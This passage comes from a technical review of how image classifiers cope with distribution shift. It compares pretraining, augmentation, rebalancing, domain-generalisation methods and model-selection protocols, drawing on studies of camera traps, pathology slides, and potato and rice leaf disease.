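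A little training can be worse than none, even with the recipe. At eight traps with more than a year of pictures, the researchers stopped training at different points and tested each model on the remaining intervals. The average was 76.2% with no training, 73.1% after the first quarter of the intervals, 77.8% after half and 82.7% after three quarters. The test intervals differed, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are a reason to check an early update before using it.

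Knowing when to update a model is difficult. From 80 camera traps, Jeon and colleagues collected equal numbers of cases where an update helped and where it hurt. Accuracy was 89.6% with the update and 64.6% with the old model in the cases where updating helped, and 65.3% and 86.2% in the cases where it hurt. They tested two rules for choosing between the models without future labels, one based on the model's confidence and the other on how far the new pictures' features lay from those of earlier ones. Each rule chose correctly 47% to 48% of the time, no better than chance.

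## When pretraining helps under shift and when it does not

Pretraining can prepare a model for lighting or scenery missing from the team's own images. It protects much less against a shortcut in those images, because the model can learn the shortcut during fine-tuning however good its starting features are.

### New conditions and learned shortcuts

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) separate the shifts where pretraining helps from those where it does not by whether they are in-support or out-of-support. A shift is in-support if every deployment image could reasonably have come from the training distribution, and out-of-support if some could not. Spurious correlation, low-data drift and changed class frequencies are in-support, while unseen data shift is out-of-support.

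Their argument uses a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. Suppose that the training inputs lie in a subspace $W$ that is smaller than the whole input space, and that the loss has a minimum. With a suitable step size, gradient descent from the starting weights $\theta_0$ then converges to

$$\hat\theta = \theta^\star_W + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\,\theta_0.$$

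The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the starting weights orthogonal to every training input, which training never changes, as in Kumar and colleagues' linear model. Pretraining affects the result only through $\theta_0$, so it can change predictions only for inputs that lie at least partly outside $W$.

In the earlier toy model, training on a constant background did not determine $u$, the weight on background brightness. If the model measures brightness relative to that background, training leaves $u$ at its starting value. A farm background will then not affect a model whose pretraining left $u$ at 0, but it will affect one that starts at $u = 5$. If the background varies and usually matches the label, the training pictures determine $u$, and both models end up relying equally on the shortcut.

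The rule holds less strictly for small datasets. A network that can classify every training picture correctly has no minimum loss, because larger weights always reduce the loss further. A small training set also spans few dimensions, so almost any new picture lies partly outside $W$, even one from the same site. The starting weights can therefore also affect ID accuracy and how much the model learns from a few exceptions to a shortcut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues discuss an earlier argument, made about language models, that pretraining helps a model generalise better from such rare exceptions. They regard this as another form of extrapolation.

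### Tests with old and new conditions

To test the distinction on images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues created four shifts in ImageNet. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained networks, one of them CLIP, in three ways and measured effective robustness relative to a network of the same design trained from scratch.

| Shift | Training pictures | Test pictures | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
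| Spurious tint | Tint linked to the class | Tint unrelated to the class | Close to zero |
| Class frequencies | One mix of classes | A different mix | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No added tint | Random tint | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

Changing the strength of the bias in the first two shifts made little difference. A pretrained model may still make fewer errors under these shifts if its ID accuracy is higher. This helps reconcile the result with Wiles and colleagues' finding that pretraining often improved performance under spurious correlation and low-data drift as well as unseen data shift.

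Natural shifts usually mix old and new conditions. To separate them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate how likely each picture in three shifted test sets was to have come from ImageNet, then split each set into pictures that resembled ImageNet's and pictures that didn't. They compared 55 pretrained models with 78 trained from scratch. On sketches, and on paintings and other renditions, pretraining raised effective robustness much more for the pictures unlike ImageNet's.

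Pretraining helped very little on ImageNetV2 for either kind. No model gained more than 1.8 points, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned pictures. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNetV2's pictures are mostly harder, not unfamiliar. So even when a classifier can tell two collections apart, pretraining may not help.

### Removing the shortcut as well

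If pretraining and rebalancing address different failures, combining them should help more than either does alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, training on 2002 to 2012 and testing on 2016 and 2017 in the region where the model did worst. They used a pretrained CLIP network to handle the shift to later years and retrained the last layer on balanced groups to handle the differences between regions. Each method gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave the most. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images, and the combination corrected most of both sets.

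Their other experiment used CelebA, where 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. A CLIP network fine-tuned on the whole dataset had very little effective robustness, measured by worst-group accuracy. They then built a training set of only 64 pictures of women. Half were originals, and the other half were copies with the hair changed from blond to non-blond or the reverse. Age and hairstyle no longer predicted the label, and because the edits went in both directions, signs of editing didn't necessarily reveal the class.

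Fine-tuning the same CLIP network on these 64 pictures gave high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though the worst-group score included men. Networks trained from scratch on pictures of this kind were also robust relative to their accuracy, but they were much less accurate, even with many more examples. Balancing the groups alone worked less well than editing the hair.

A team collecting leaf images could approximate this design by photographing a healthy and a diseased leaf at the same spot, with the same phone and in the same light. But the number 64 may not apply to leaves, because CLIP's pretraining data probably included far more pictures of hair than of late blight.

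### Which pretraining pictures help

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) changed one property of the pretraining images at a time. Most of these images came from ImageNet or iNaturalist. They then fine-tuned several kinds of network on iWildCam and compared macro-F1 on images from familiar and new cameras.

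| Pretraining pictures | Effective robustness at new cameras |
|---|---|
| 25,000 pictures | Lower than with full ImageNet, but well above training from scratch |
| 5,000 pictures | About the same as training from scratch |
| 1,000 classes merged into 232 | Slightly lower |
| 1,000 classes merged into 5 | Lower, but still above training from scratch |
| Only objects instead of only animals | About the same |
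| A third as many subclasses in each class | About the same |
| Computer-generated fractals | Much lower, but above training from scratch |
| 150,000 pictures from a diffusion model | About the same as 150,000 real pictures |

The number of pretraining images mattered most. Even 25,000 images, about a fifth of the size of iWildCam's training set, brought a clear gain. Pretraining on objects worked nearly as well as pretraining on animals, although the task was to identify animals. Animals in the object images are unlikely to explain this, because very few ImageNet images show both. The images needed to look natural, and at a million images, those from the diffusion model worked slightly less well than real photographs.

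The benefit of more pretraining data has a limit, at least on iWildCam. After fine-tuning, CLIP models pretrained on 15 million or 400 million captioned images had the same effective robustness as models pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, although their scores differed. Fang and colleagues had traced CLIP's robustness under ImageNet's distribution shifts to its varied training images, but that advantage over ImageNet pretraining evidently did not survive ordinary fine-tuning on iWildCam.

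These experiments fine-tuned on 129,809 images, so they don't show what matters most to a team with a few hundred. The pattern also doesn't hold on every dataset. Ramanujan and colleagues note that pretraining brings no comparable change in effective robustness on the satellite dataset, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues did find some effective robustness there. The two groups used different scores, and the worst-region accuracy used by Cohen-Wang and colleagues may show gains that an average hides.

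### Comparing starting models with fewer pictures

The benchmark by Singh and colleagues covers smaller training sets, though still with at least a thousand pictures.

| Dataset | Three reduced training sets | Full training set | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000, 5,000 and about 13,000 | About 1.3 million | Five collections, including sketches and renditions |
| iWildCam | 1,370, 12,973 and 25,931 | 129,809 | 14,961 pictures from new cameras |
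| Camelyon17 | 3,000, 15,000 and 30,000 | 302,436 | 34,904 patches from a new hospital |

The starting models included conventional networks and vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. Some were pretrained on labeled pictures, while others were self-supervised, meaning they learned from pictures without labels. DINO, for example, learns to give different crops of a picture similar features, and MSN does the same for complete and partly hidden views.

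The table compares transformers of the same basic size. All except zero-shot CLIP have a frozen encoder and a new classifier. The scores are accuracy on the shifted tests, averaged over the three reduced training sets. For iWildCam and Camelyon17, each class counts equally in the accuracy.

| Starting model | ImageNet shifts | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 57.4% | 16.8% | 51.6% |
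| CLIP | 27.5% | 19.1% | 77.3% |
| Labelled ImageNet-21k | Not tested | 16.9% | 81.1% |
| Labelled ImageNet | Not tested | 18.6% | 83.2% |
| MSN, ImageNet without labels | 22.8% | 19.7% | 78.8% |
| DINO, ImageNet without labels | 22.0% | 19.8% | 84.3% |

CLIP clearly beat DINO and MSN on ImageNet's shifts, although both had been pretrained on ImageNet itself. CLIP's training captions probably covered ImageNet's everyday objects much better than tumour patches, on which its zero-shot accuracy was close to chance. DINO beat CLIP by seven points on images from the new hospital but by only 0.7 points on images from new cameras, too small a gap to show which is better there. On both specialised tasks, pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k also gave worse results than pretraining on ordinary ImageNet, so a larger pretraining set isn't a safe basis for choosing a model.

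No single model or size was best everywhere. Among self-supervised models, a smaller MSN transformer did best on images from new cameras, and a smaller DINO transformer did best on those from the new hospital. Self-supervised transformers generally outperformed both self-supervised conventional networks and models pretrained with labels.

### High effective robustness with low accuracy

Zero-shot CLIP's score on iWildCam illustrates a weakness of effective robustness. Its accuracy was 9.67% on familiar cameras and 16.82% on new ones. The baseline that Singh and colleagues fitted to ImageNet-pretrained models has slope 0.850 and intercept −0.496, so the expected accuracy at new cameras is

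$$\sigma\big(0.850 \times \operatorname{logit}(0.0967) - 0.496\big) = \sigma(-2.395) = 8.4\%.$$

Zero-shot CLIP has an effective robustness of about 8.5 points, more than any other intervention tested with the full iWildCam dataset. But an MSN transformer trained on that dataset reached 40.0% at new cameras, which gives zero-shot CLIP a relative robustness of −23.2 points.

Even the 8.5-point difference may not reflect robustness. Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on images from either set of cameras, so the second test set may just have been easier for it, perhaps because of a different mix of species.

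### Which interventions worked with few pictures

Singh and colleagues then applied the fine-tuning methods described earlier to MSN and CLIP: probing before fine-tuning, averaging weights with WiSE-FT, and model soups. On ImageNet they also tested RobustViT. They counted an improvement as significant if accuracy under shift was higher than the reference MSN model's and at least one standard deviation above the baseline. An intervention had to meet both conditions with the full dataset and with most of the reduced ones.

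Most interventions met this standard on ImageNet, but only WiSE-FT with CLIP met it on all three datasets. The table compares its accuracy under shift with that of two other methods and DINO.

| Training pictures | DINO | CLIP, probe then fine-tune | CLIP, model soup | CLIP, WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, 1,370 | 13.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 22.9% |
| iWildCam, 12,973 | 21.9% | 23.9% | 22.7% | 31.6% |
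| iWildCam, 25,931 | 23.8% | 29.8% | 25.1% | 35.4% |
| iWildCam, 129,809 | 43.0% | 33.9% | 35.1% | 44.9% |
| Camelyon17, 3,000 | 86.4% | 80.8% | 76.2% | 88.9% |
| Camelyon17, 15,000 | 83.9% | 76.8% | 78.7% | 86.8% |
| Camelyon17, 30,000 | 82.7% | 71.0% | 81.0% | 87.8% |
| Camelyon17, 302,436 | 81.8% | 87.7% | 89.6% | 94.4% |

DINO's encoder was frozen for the reduced datasets and fine-tuned for the full ones. CLIP trailed DINO on iWildCam when both were frozen but led it after fine-tuning with WiSE-FT. The ranking therefore depends on how a developer adapts each model as well as on its pretraining.

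On Camelyon17, however, the method called WiSE-FT did not average any weights. Singh and colleagues tried $a = 0$, 0.5 and 1 and chose 1, which keeps only the fine-tuned weights. With the reduced datasets, mean accuracy at the new hospital was 60.0% for $a = 0.5$ and 87.7% for $a = 1$. This result supports full fine-tuning from CLIP's caption-based head. Averaging the weights would have lowered accuracy considerably because the zero-shot model was almost guessing.

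The comparison with the probing-first method is also uncertain. As the reduced Camelyon17 set grew from 3,000 to 30,000 patches, that method's accuracy on hospitals seen in training fell from 87.6% to 76.1%. More data of the same kind shouldn't normally reduce this accuracy, so unsuitable training settings may explain part of the method's poor results.

These rankings are a poor guide to the models' successors, because CLIP and DINO date from 2021 and MSN from 2022. DINOv2 followed in 2023 and DINOv3 in 2025. DINOv3 has up to seven billion parameters and was pretrained on 1.7 billion images. Although CLIP scored low here, BioCLIP 2's results in StreamTrap show that zero-shot use can now work well for wildlife at many sites when the developer knows which species live there.

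### A British classifier from a European one

Fergus tested newer models in his British camera-trap study. He started with DeepFaune, a classifier for European wildlife built on DINOv2. He replaced its head with one for 28 British classes, trained the new head alone, and then also trained the last four of the encoder's 24 blocks at a low learning rate.

He repeated this with random subsets of his 42,719 training crops. He also repeated the smallest and largest runs starting from a newer DeepFaune classifier built on DINOv3. The table gives scores on the citizen-science pictures, averaged over three runs, with coarse labels such as "squirrel" counted as correct.

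| Training crops | DINOv2 base, accuracy | DINOv2 base, macro-F1 | DINOv3 base, accuracy | DINOv3 base, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,270 | 88.7% | 0.838 | 90.1% | 0.846 |
| 10,681 | 88.8% | 0.843 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 21,360 | 88.2% | 0.838 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 42,719 | 87.9% | 0.839 | 90.3% | 0.857 |

Training on a tenth of the crops, about 150 per class on average, gave about the same accuracy as training on all of them. With the older base, training on that tenth took 22 minutes on one graphics card. Differences between subsets were no larger than the variation between runs, except for a small macro-F1 gain with the newer base.

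The figure of 150 isn't a general minimum, because the starting classifier had already learned from camera-trap pictures of European animals, including many of the same species. Fine-tuning mainly had to fit the new labels. A blight classifier built from a general network lacks that advantage. Taking image crops at random also reduced the number of pictures more than the variety of sites, which may be why performance fell so little. Finally, 150 is an average over classes of uneven size, only half of which appear in the test set.

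Regional fine-tuning helped most clearly with the labels. The next table compares Fergus's two released models with the newer DeepFaune and with SpeciesNet, a global classifier trained on more than 65 million pictures.

| Model | Exact species | Coarser labels |
|---|---|---|
| British model, DINOv2 base | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| British model, DINOv3 base | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepFaune, DINOv3 | 56.5% | 91.4% |
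| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% |

DeepFaune has no separate labels for red and grey squirrels, and SpeciesNet often gives a family or broader group when its confidence is low. Their low scores for exact species are therefore due more to the labels they output than to failures of recognition. Telling the two squirrels apart still matters in Britain, where red squirrels are protected and grey squirrels are invasive.

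Changing the base model without adding British pictures narrowed DeepFaune's lead on coarser labels from 2.6 to 0.8 points. The remaining lead could be chance in a test that resamples contributors ($p = 0.53$). Most of the gain came from fewer confusions between species. For example, the number of roe deer labelled as fallow deer fell from 407 to 126. Errors on empty frames didn't fall. Both British models labelled 848 empty frames as animals, because a separate detector had already marked an animal there and the classifier had no "empty" label.

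The newer base may not help as much at new sites. On pictures from contributors with no known copies in the training archive, the two British models differed by only 0.1 points. The bases also differ in input resolution and possibly in training data, so DINOv3 itself may not account for all of the improvement elsewhere.

### General and medical pretraining

Medical images look less like ordinary photographs than camera-trap pictures do, so specialised pretraining has more room to help. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv3 as a frozen encoder against medical models. In one test, they trained classifiers on whole slides of lymph-node tissue from Camelyon16, then tested them on that collection's test slides and on 324 Camelyon17 slides from medical centres that hadn't contributed to Camelyon16.

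| Frozen encoder | Pretraining | Accuracy, Camelyon16 | Accuracy, new centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 71.3% | 72.3% |
| DINOv3, small | General photographs | 84.7% | 76.1% |
| DINOv3, base | General photographs | 80.0% | 71.0% |
| UNI | Pathology images | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| CONCH | Pathology images | 94.4% | 93.9% |

The pathology models were far more accurate than DINOv3 and lost almost no accuracy at the new centres. Both sizes of DINOv3 lost about nine points, and the larger one did worse. Fine-tuning might improve DINOv3, but as a frozen encoder it could not replace a model pretrained on tissue.

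Specialised pretraining didn't always give better results. On a chest X-ray collection with 14 conditions, the largest DINOv3 model tested had an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.777 for BiomedCLIP, which was pretrained on images and captions from medical articles. BiomedCLIP did better on pneumonia, 0.883 to 0.871. On CT scans, the best DINOv3 model scored 0.798 and a specialised model scored 0.731, but the specialised model had been pretrained on only about 50,000 scans. These three tests used held-out images from the training collections, so they are weak evidence of how the models would perform at new hospitals.

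Liu and colleagues also found that DINOv3's features failed badly at outlining neurons in electron-microscope images and tumours in PET scans, which show metabolic activity. A strong general model may therefore lack useful features for some kinds of image. In *Rethinking Pretraining for Specialized Design Data*, Haridis and Zhou (2026) found that, on 1,901 historical ornament designs, training from scratch on seven random crops per picture nearly matched ImageNet pretraining with one crop. They did not test either approach under shift.

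### Potato leaves in the field

In *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis*, Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven pretrained networks on PlantVillage's 2,152 potato pictures and tested them on 945 field pictures from a phone app, Africa, Peru and the internet. They also tested two CLIP models without fine-tuning, using six written descriptions of each class, such as brown spots with yellow halos for early blight.

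| Model | Type | Parameters in image network | Macro-F1 in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Conventional | 25.5 million | 30.2 |
| InceptionV3 | Conventional | 23.8 million | 32.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Conventional | 5.3 million | 33.7 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 28 million | 35.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | Transformer | 86 million | 47.1 |
| Swin-S | Transformer | 50 million | 52.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86 million | 61.4 |
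| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Zero-shot | 86 million | 56.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Zero-shot | 86 million | 66.3 |

A model that always answered "late blight", the most common class in the field set, would score about 22, so the conventional networks had learned little that carried over to the new setting. Benabbas and colleagues attribute the transformers' better results to their ability to relate distant parts of a picture. Size is another possible explanation, since Swin-T, the only transformer about as small as the conventional networks, did just slightly better than them.

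Zero-shot CLIP had the highest macro-F1 without training on any PlantVillage pictures, so it couldn't learn PlantVillage's shortcuts. But ViT-B/16 ranked the classes better, with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89 across five training runs, compared with 0.80 for CLIP. Class frequencies may explain why the model with the higher AUC had the lower F1. Healthy leaves make up 7% of the potato pictures in PlantVillage and 28% in the field set. Unlike F1, AUC doesn't depend on where a model sets the boundary between classes, so logit adjustment might raise ViT-B/16's F1 without new pictures. CLIP's score could also change with the wording of the descriptions, and a developer without field pictures can't test this directly.

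## Comparing and choosing remedies without deployment data

Rebalancing, augmentation and pretraining each work under some shifts and fail under others, and a developer has to choose between them before seeing any deployment images. Large comparisons of these methods narrow the choice, and tests on held-out sites can narrow it further, but some decisions have to wait until the model is in use.

### Nineteen methods under three shifts

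Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods under the three shifts they had defined. Four of their six datasets show simple objects, such as coloured shapes and toys, and the other two are Camelyon17 and iWildCam. The baseline was a ResNet trained from scratch, with extra sampling of rare attribute combinations.

| Approach | Methods |
|---|---|
| Network design | Three sizes of ResNet, a vision transformer, a simple multilayer network |
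| Generic augmentation | Random crops with colour changes, RandAugment, AugMix, AutoAugment |
| Learned augmentation | CycleGAN, a form of image translation |
| Ignoring the site | IRM, CORAL, DANN, SagNet, MixUp between sites |
| Adapting to errors or sites | JTT, which retrains with extra weight on the first model's mistakes; BN-Adapt, which recomputes normalisation statistics |
| Better starting features | ImageNet pretraining; β-VAE, which learns to compress and rebuild pictures |

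No method won everywhere, but each shift had a leader when they combined the datasets.

| Shift | Best overall | Also helped |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Learned augmentation | Pretraining, crops with colour changes |
| Low-data drift | Pretraining | Learned augmentation, crops with colour changes, most site-ignoring methods |
| Unseen data shift | Pretraining, crops with colour changes | DANN, learned augmentation, other generic augmentation |

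Learned augmentation is a good remedy for spurious correlation because it can add examples to rare groups. If one hospital had almost no tumour patches, a model that translates patches between hospital styles can make more by converting tumour patches from another hospital. This requires every training picture to be labelled by hospital, and the model can't imitate a hospital it wasn't trained on, which may be why learned augmentation helped less under unseen data shift.

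The overall rankings don't show which methods failed on the two realistic datasets, Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Under unseen data shift, pretraining did best on the simple datasets, but augmentation or DANN did best on Camelyon17, and the transformer or the simple multilayer network did best on iWildCam. Pretraining also failed to help with spurious correlation on Camelyon17. Its failure there is unsurprising, since ImageNet's photographs look little like stained tissue. The iWildCam result is more surprising, because Ramanujan and colleagues found that pretraining clearly helped at new cameras. The choice of metric may explain the difference. Wiles and colleagues used plain accuracy, and 37% of iWildCam's training pictures are empty frames, so a crude network can score well without recognising many animals. Ramanujan and colleagues used macro-F1, which doesn't reward this.

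Generic augmentation helped when it imitated real variation. Wiles and colleagues tested RandAugment's operations one at a time, and none gave a large gain on every dataset. Colour changes helped on most datasets but lowered accuracy on Camelyon17. This makes it less likely that RandAugment helped Liu and colleagues on Camelyon17 by changing colour, as suggested earlier. It isn't evidence against stain jitter, which changes colour only in ways that the two dyes can.

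With a smaller training set, generic augmentation performed poorly, while pretraining and learned augmentation kept their advantage. The paper doesn't explain this result directly. Its nearest explanation is that a network wastes capacity when it learns to ignore variation that doesn't occur in the test pictures. That waste may do more harm when there are few pictures to learn the object from. Pretraining also adds information from other pictures, which altered copies of the training pictures can't do. The networks trained with augmentation weren't pretrained, so the result doesn't show that a team fine-tuning a pretrained network on pictures of 80 leaves should avoid generic augmentation.

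Even the choice of label changed the results. On a dataset of coloured shapes, the methods differed in accuracy when naming a shape in an unseen colour, but all were nearly perfect when naming the colour of an unseen shape. A ranking from one task is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the images are the same.

### Training a network to ignore the site

Several of the 19 methods use site labels to look for features that work the same way at every site. Let $z$ be the features that a network computes from an image.

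DANN adds a second network that tries to identify the site from $z$. The main network learns to classify the picture while making the second network fail:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(z) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{site}}(z).$$

CORAL penalises differences between sites in the mean and covariance of the features, without using a second network. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) allows the features to differ between sites but requires the same final classifier to be best at every site.

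Matching feature distributions across sites can reduce accuracy when class frequencies differ between the sites. Suppose half the leaves at one site are diseased and 5% at another. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both sites, any classifier that uses them must label the same share $r$ of leaves diseased at each. Its error is then at least $|r - 0.5|$ at the first site and $|r - 0.05|$ at the second, so the two error rates add up to at least 45 percentage points, however clear the symptoms are. IRM avoids this problem because a classifier that identifies disease perfectly from the lesions is the best one at both sites.

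IRM has a different weakness, which Slavutsky and Blei (2026) examine in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*. If hospitals use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia, the same X-ray can have different labels, and in general no set of features makes the hospital irrelevant. They give each site its own offset instead:

$$\operatorname{logit} p(y = 1 \mid x, \text{site}) = \beta^\top f(x) + \gamma_{\text{site}}, \qquad \gamma_{\text{site}} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

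During training, the offset can account for a hospital that diagnoses pneumonia unusually often, so the shared features $f(x)$ don't need to capture that difference. At a new hospital the offset is unknown but zero on average, so the model predicts pneumonia when $\beta^\top f(x)$ is positive. This approach outperformed invariance methods in the paper's experiments. It assumes that new hospitals resemble a random draw from the same population as the training hospitals.

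### Why ordinary training matched these methods in DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark for comparing such methods under equal conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 models with 14 algorithms on seven datasets, each divided into domains such as camera locations or drawing styles. They tested each model on a domain left out of training. They chose training settings by accuracy on one of three sets of images: held-out images from the training domains, each training domain left out in turn, or images from the test domain. The table shows average accuracy in the test domains.

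| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen by leaving one out | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

They conclude that no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point. That is true in the first and last columns, but CORAL beat ordinary training by 1.8 points in the middle one. The broader conclusion that these methods add little still holds, because they found no statistically significant improvement over ordinary training.

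Wiles and colleagues present their results as more encouraging than DomainBed's, but the two studies differ mostly in their baselines. DomainBed's baseline already includes ImageNet pretraining, random crops and colour changes. Wiles and colleagues used a plainer baseline, and these methods were among those that improved on it most. They also found that the site-ignoring methods rarely did much better than generic augmentation. Both studies therefore support trying pretraining and suitable augmentation before a more specialised objective.

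The choice of network also mattered more than the choice of algorithm in DomainBed. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 3.7 points. Augmentation added only 0.5 points, although the pretrained networks had already learned from augmented images.

Liu and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern across seven pretrained models. The table gives each method's average result over those models, and the last column shows how much the results of ordinary training with augmentation varied between them.

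| Dataset and score | Ordinary, augmented | Group DRO | CORAL | Range for ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 82.5% | 88.0% | 82.4% | 76.3% to 88.5% |
| Satellite, worst region | 36.6% | 36.9% | 37.1% | 34.5% to 39.1% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 91.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 85.5% to 93.9% |
| iWildCam, new cameras (F1) | 35.4 | 18.0 | 37.0 | 28.4 to 40.9 |
| DomainNet, new styles | 45.8% | 37.8% | 45.7% | 40.9% to 49.8% |

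Group DRO clearly helped on Waterbirds, whose groups capture the shortcut exactly, but it roughly halved the score on iWildCam. On every other dataset, the choice of pretrained model mattered more than the choice of training method.

Liu and colleagues suggest that CORAL does worse on small datasets because it has to estimate means and covariances from few pictures. Their explanation is reasonable, since 2,048 features have about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances, which 80 pictures can't determine. But it doesn't explain the result on Camelyon17, which has more than twice as many training pictures as iWildCam.

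More recent results still favour ordinary training. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that IRM and two related methods brought no consistent improvement on three DomainBed collections. Its own method gained 2.1 to 4.2 points with a frozen encoder. With the whole network fine-tuned on one test split, that method scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for IRM. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a study in which a better-tuned version of ordinary training beat all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. But it also proves that pooling data from all sites is not the best strategy when the link between picture and label varies by site and the model can use information about the site.

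### Rice leaves from three collections

Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, compared several remedies using 5,419 pictures from three collections. Paul describes two of the collections as field pictures and the third as studio pictures on white backgrounds, although the third dataset's own title calls it a "real-field" collection. Paul trained three conventional networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, on one collection and tested them on another, covering all six train-test pairs.

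Average macro-F1 was 0.719 within a collection and 0.436 between collections. The table shows how each remedy changed the second figure.

| Remedy | Change in macro-F1 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong" augmentation | +0.070 | 15 of 18 comparisons improved; reported $p < 0.001$ |
| Masking everything but the leaf | +0.066 | $p = 0.062$ over two random seeds |
| Frozen DINOv2 features with a new classifier | +0.015 | No clear gain |
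| Batch-normalisation adaptation, ResNet-50 | −0.119 | Worse in all 6 directions |
| Same, EfficientNet-B0 | −0.060 | Worse in 4 of 6 |
| Same, MobileNetV2 | +0.013 | Worse in 3 of 6 |

The average of 0.436 is about what guessing would give. A network could be tested only on classes that both collections share, which means two classes in four of the six directions and three in the other two. Random guesses score about 0.50 with two equally common classes and 0.33 with three, which averages 0.44 across the six directions. Uneven class frequencies would lower this somewhat. Even with augmentation, the networks reached only 0.506, so very little of what they learned about disease transferred between collections.

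The drop from 0.719 to 0.436 probably understates the effect of the shift. The higher figure comes from tests on each collection's full list of diseases, which is harder than choosing between two or three. Testing within each collection on only the shared classes would probably have given a higher starting score.

The gain from augmentation is also hard to interpret. Paul lists flips, rotations and colour changes as part of the normal training procedure, then gives the same transforms as "strong" augmentation. The 0.070 gain is the benefit of ordinary augmentation if the baseline used none of these transforms, but its source is unknown if the baseline used all of them.

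The reported significance also needs caution. Paul's test statistic of 120 would give a $p$-value above 0.1 with 18 non-zero differences. The same statistic would give $p < 0.001$ if three differences were exactly zero and the other 15 were positive, but Paul also reports that one comparison got slightly worse. The 18 comparisons aren't independent, because three networks share each of the six directions, and all the directions reuse the same three collections. The masking test also counts two random seeds as separate evidence. Each seed alone gave $p = 0.081$ and $p = 0.417$, respectively. A different masking method gave a smaller gain of 0.040.

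The harm from batch-normalisation adaptation is easier to explain. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and the adaptation recomputes both from the new images. If the new collection has more diseased leaves, the mean changes even when every leaf looks the same as before. The harm was larger where class frequencies differed more (rank correlation 0.62). It was also largest in ResNet-50, which Paul attributes to that network having more of these layers. But the standard versions of ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 have almost the same number (53 and 52), so the number of layers can't explain why ResNet-50 was harmed and MobileNetV2 wasn't.

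### Choosing a model before deployment

A developer who has tried several remedies must choose one, along with its learning rate and other settings. DomainBed includes three methods for making this choice, each based on different assumptions.

| Pictures used to choose | Assumption | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training sites | Deployment resembles training | Favours shortcuts that work at those sites |
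| Each training site in turn | New sites vary as the training sites do | Few sites, so a noisy choice |
| Pictures from the test site | Labelled pictures are available | The test no longer measures performance at an unseen site |

A developer who has labelled deployment pictures can sensibly use some of them to choose a model, but it is a mistake to report accuracy on those same pictures as if the site were new. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that test information can also leak earlier, when researchers choose the range of settings to search. It also objects to choosing different settings for each test domain, because a developer releasing one model for many sites can't do that.

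Testing on a left-out site looks more like deployment than testing on familiar sites, but it led to worse choices in DomainBed. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings this way, average accuracy under ordinary training was 3.4 points lower. About 2.1 of those points come from one artificial collection, in which the link between a digit's colour and its label changes between domains. The average difference across the other collections is 1.5 points.

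On the camera-trap collection, how settings were chosen mattered more than the training method. Ordinary training scored 41.4% with leave-one-out selection, 46.1% with selection on the training cameras and 53.0% with selection on the test camera. The settings tried therefore included good ones, but neither way of choosing without test pictures reliably found them. Wiles and colleagues also had mixed results with real held-out sites. Choosing settings on a separate hospital worked slightly better for Camelyon17, but choosing them on familiar cameras worked best for iWildCam.

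Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tried to combine the two approaches in a single selection rule. The rule starts with 64 combinations of settings and keeps the 16 with the best accuracy on held-out pictures from the training domains. It then leaves out each domain in turn and chooses the combination for which mean accuracy minus the standard deviation between domains is highest. Zaveri developed the rule on two collections and fixed it before testing it on two others, so the test data couldn't influence its design.

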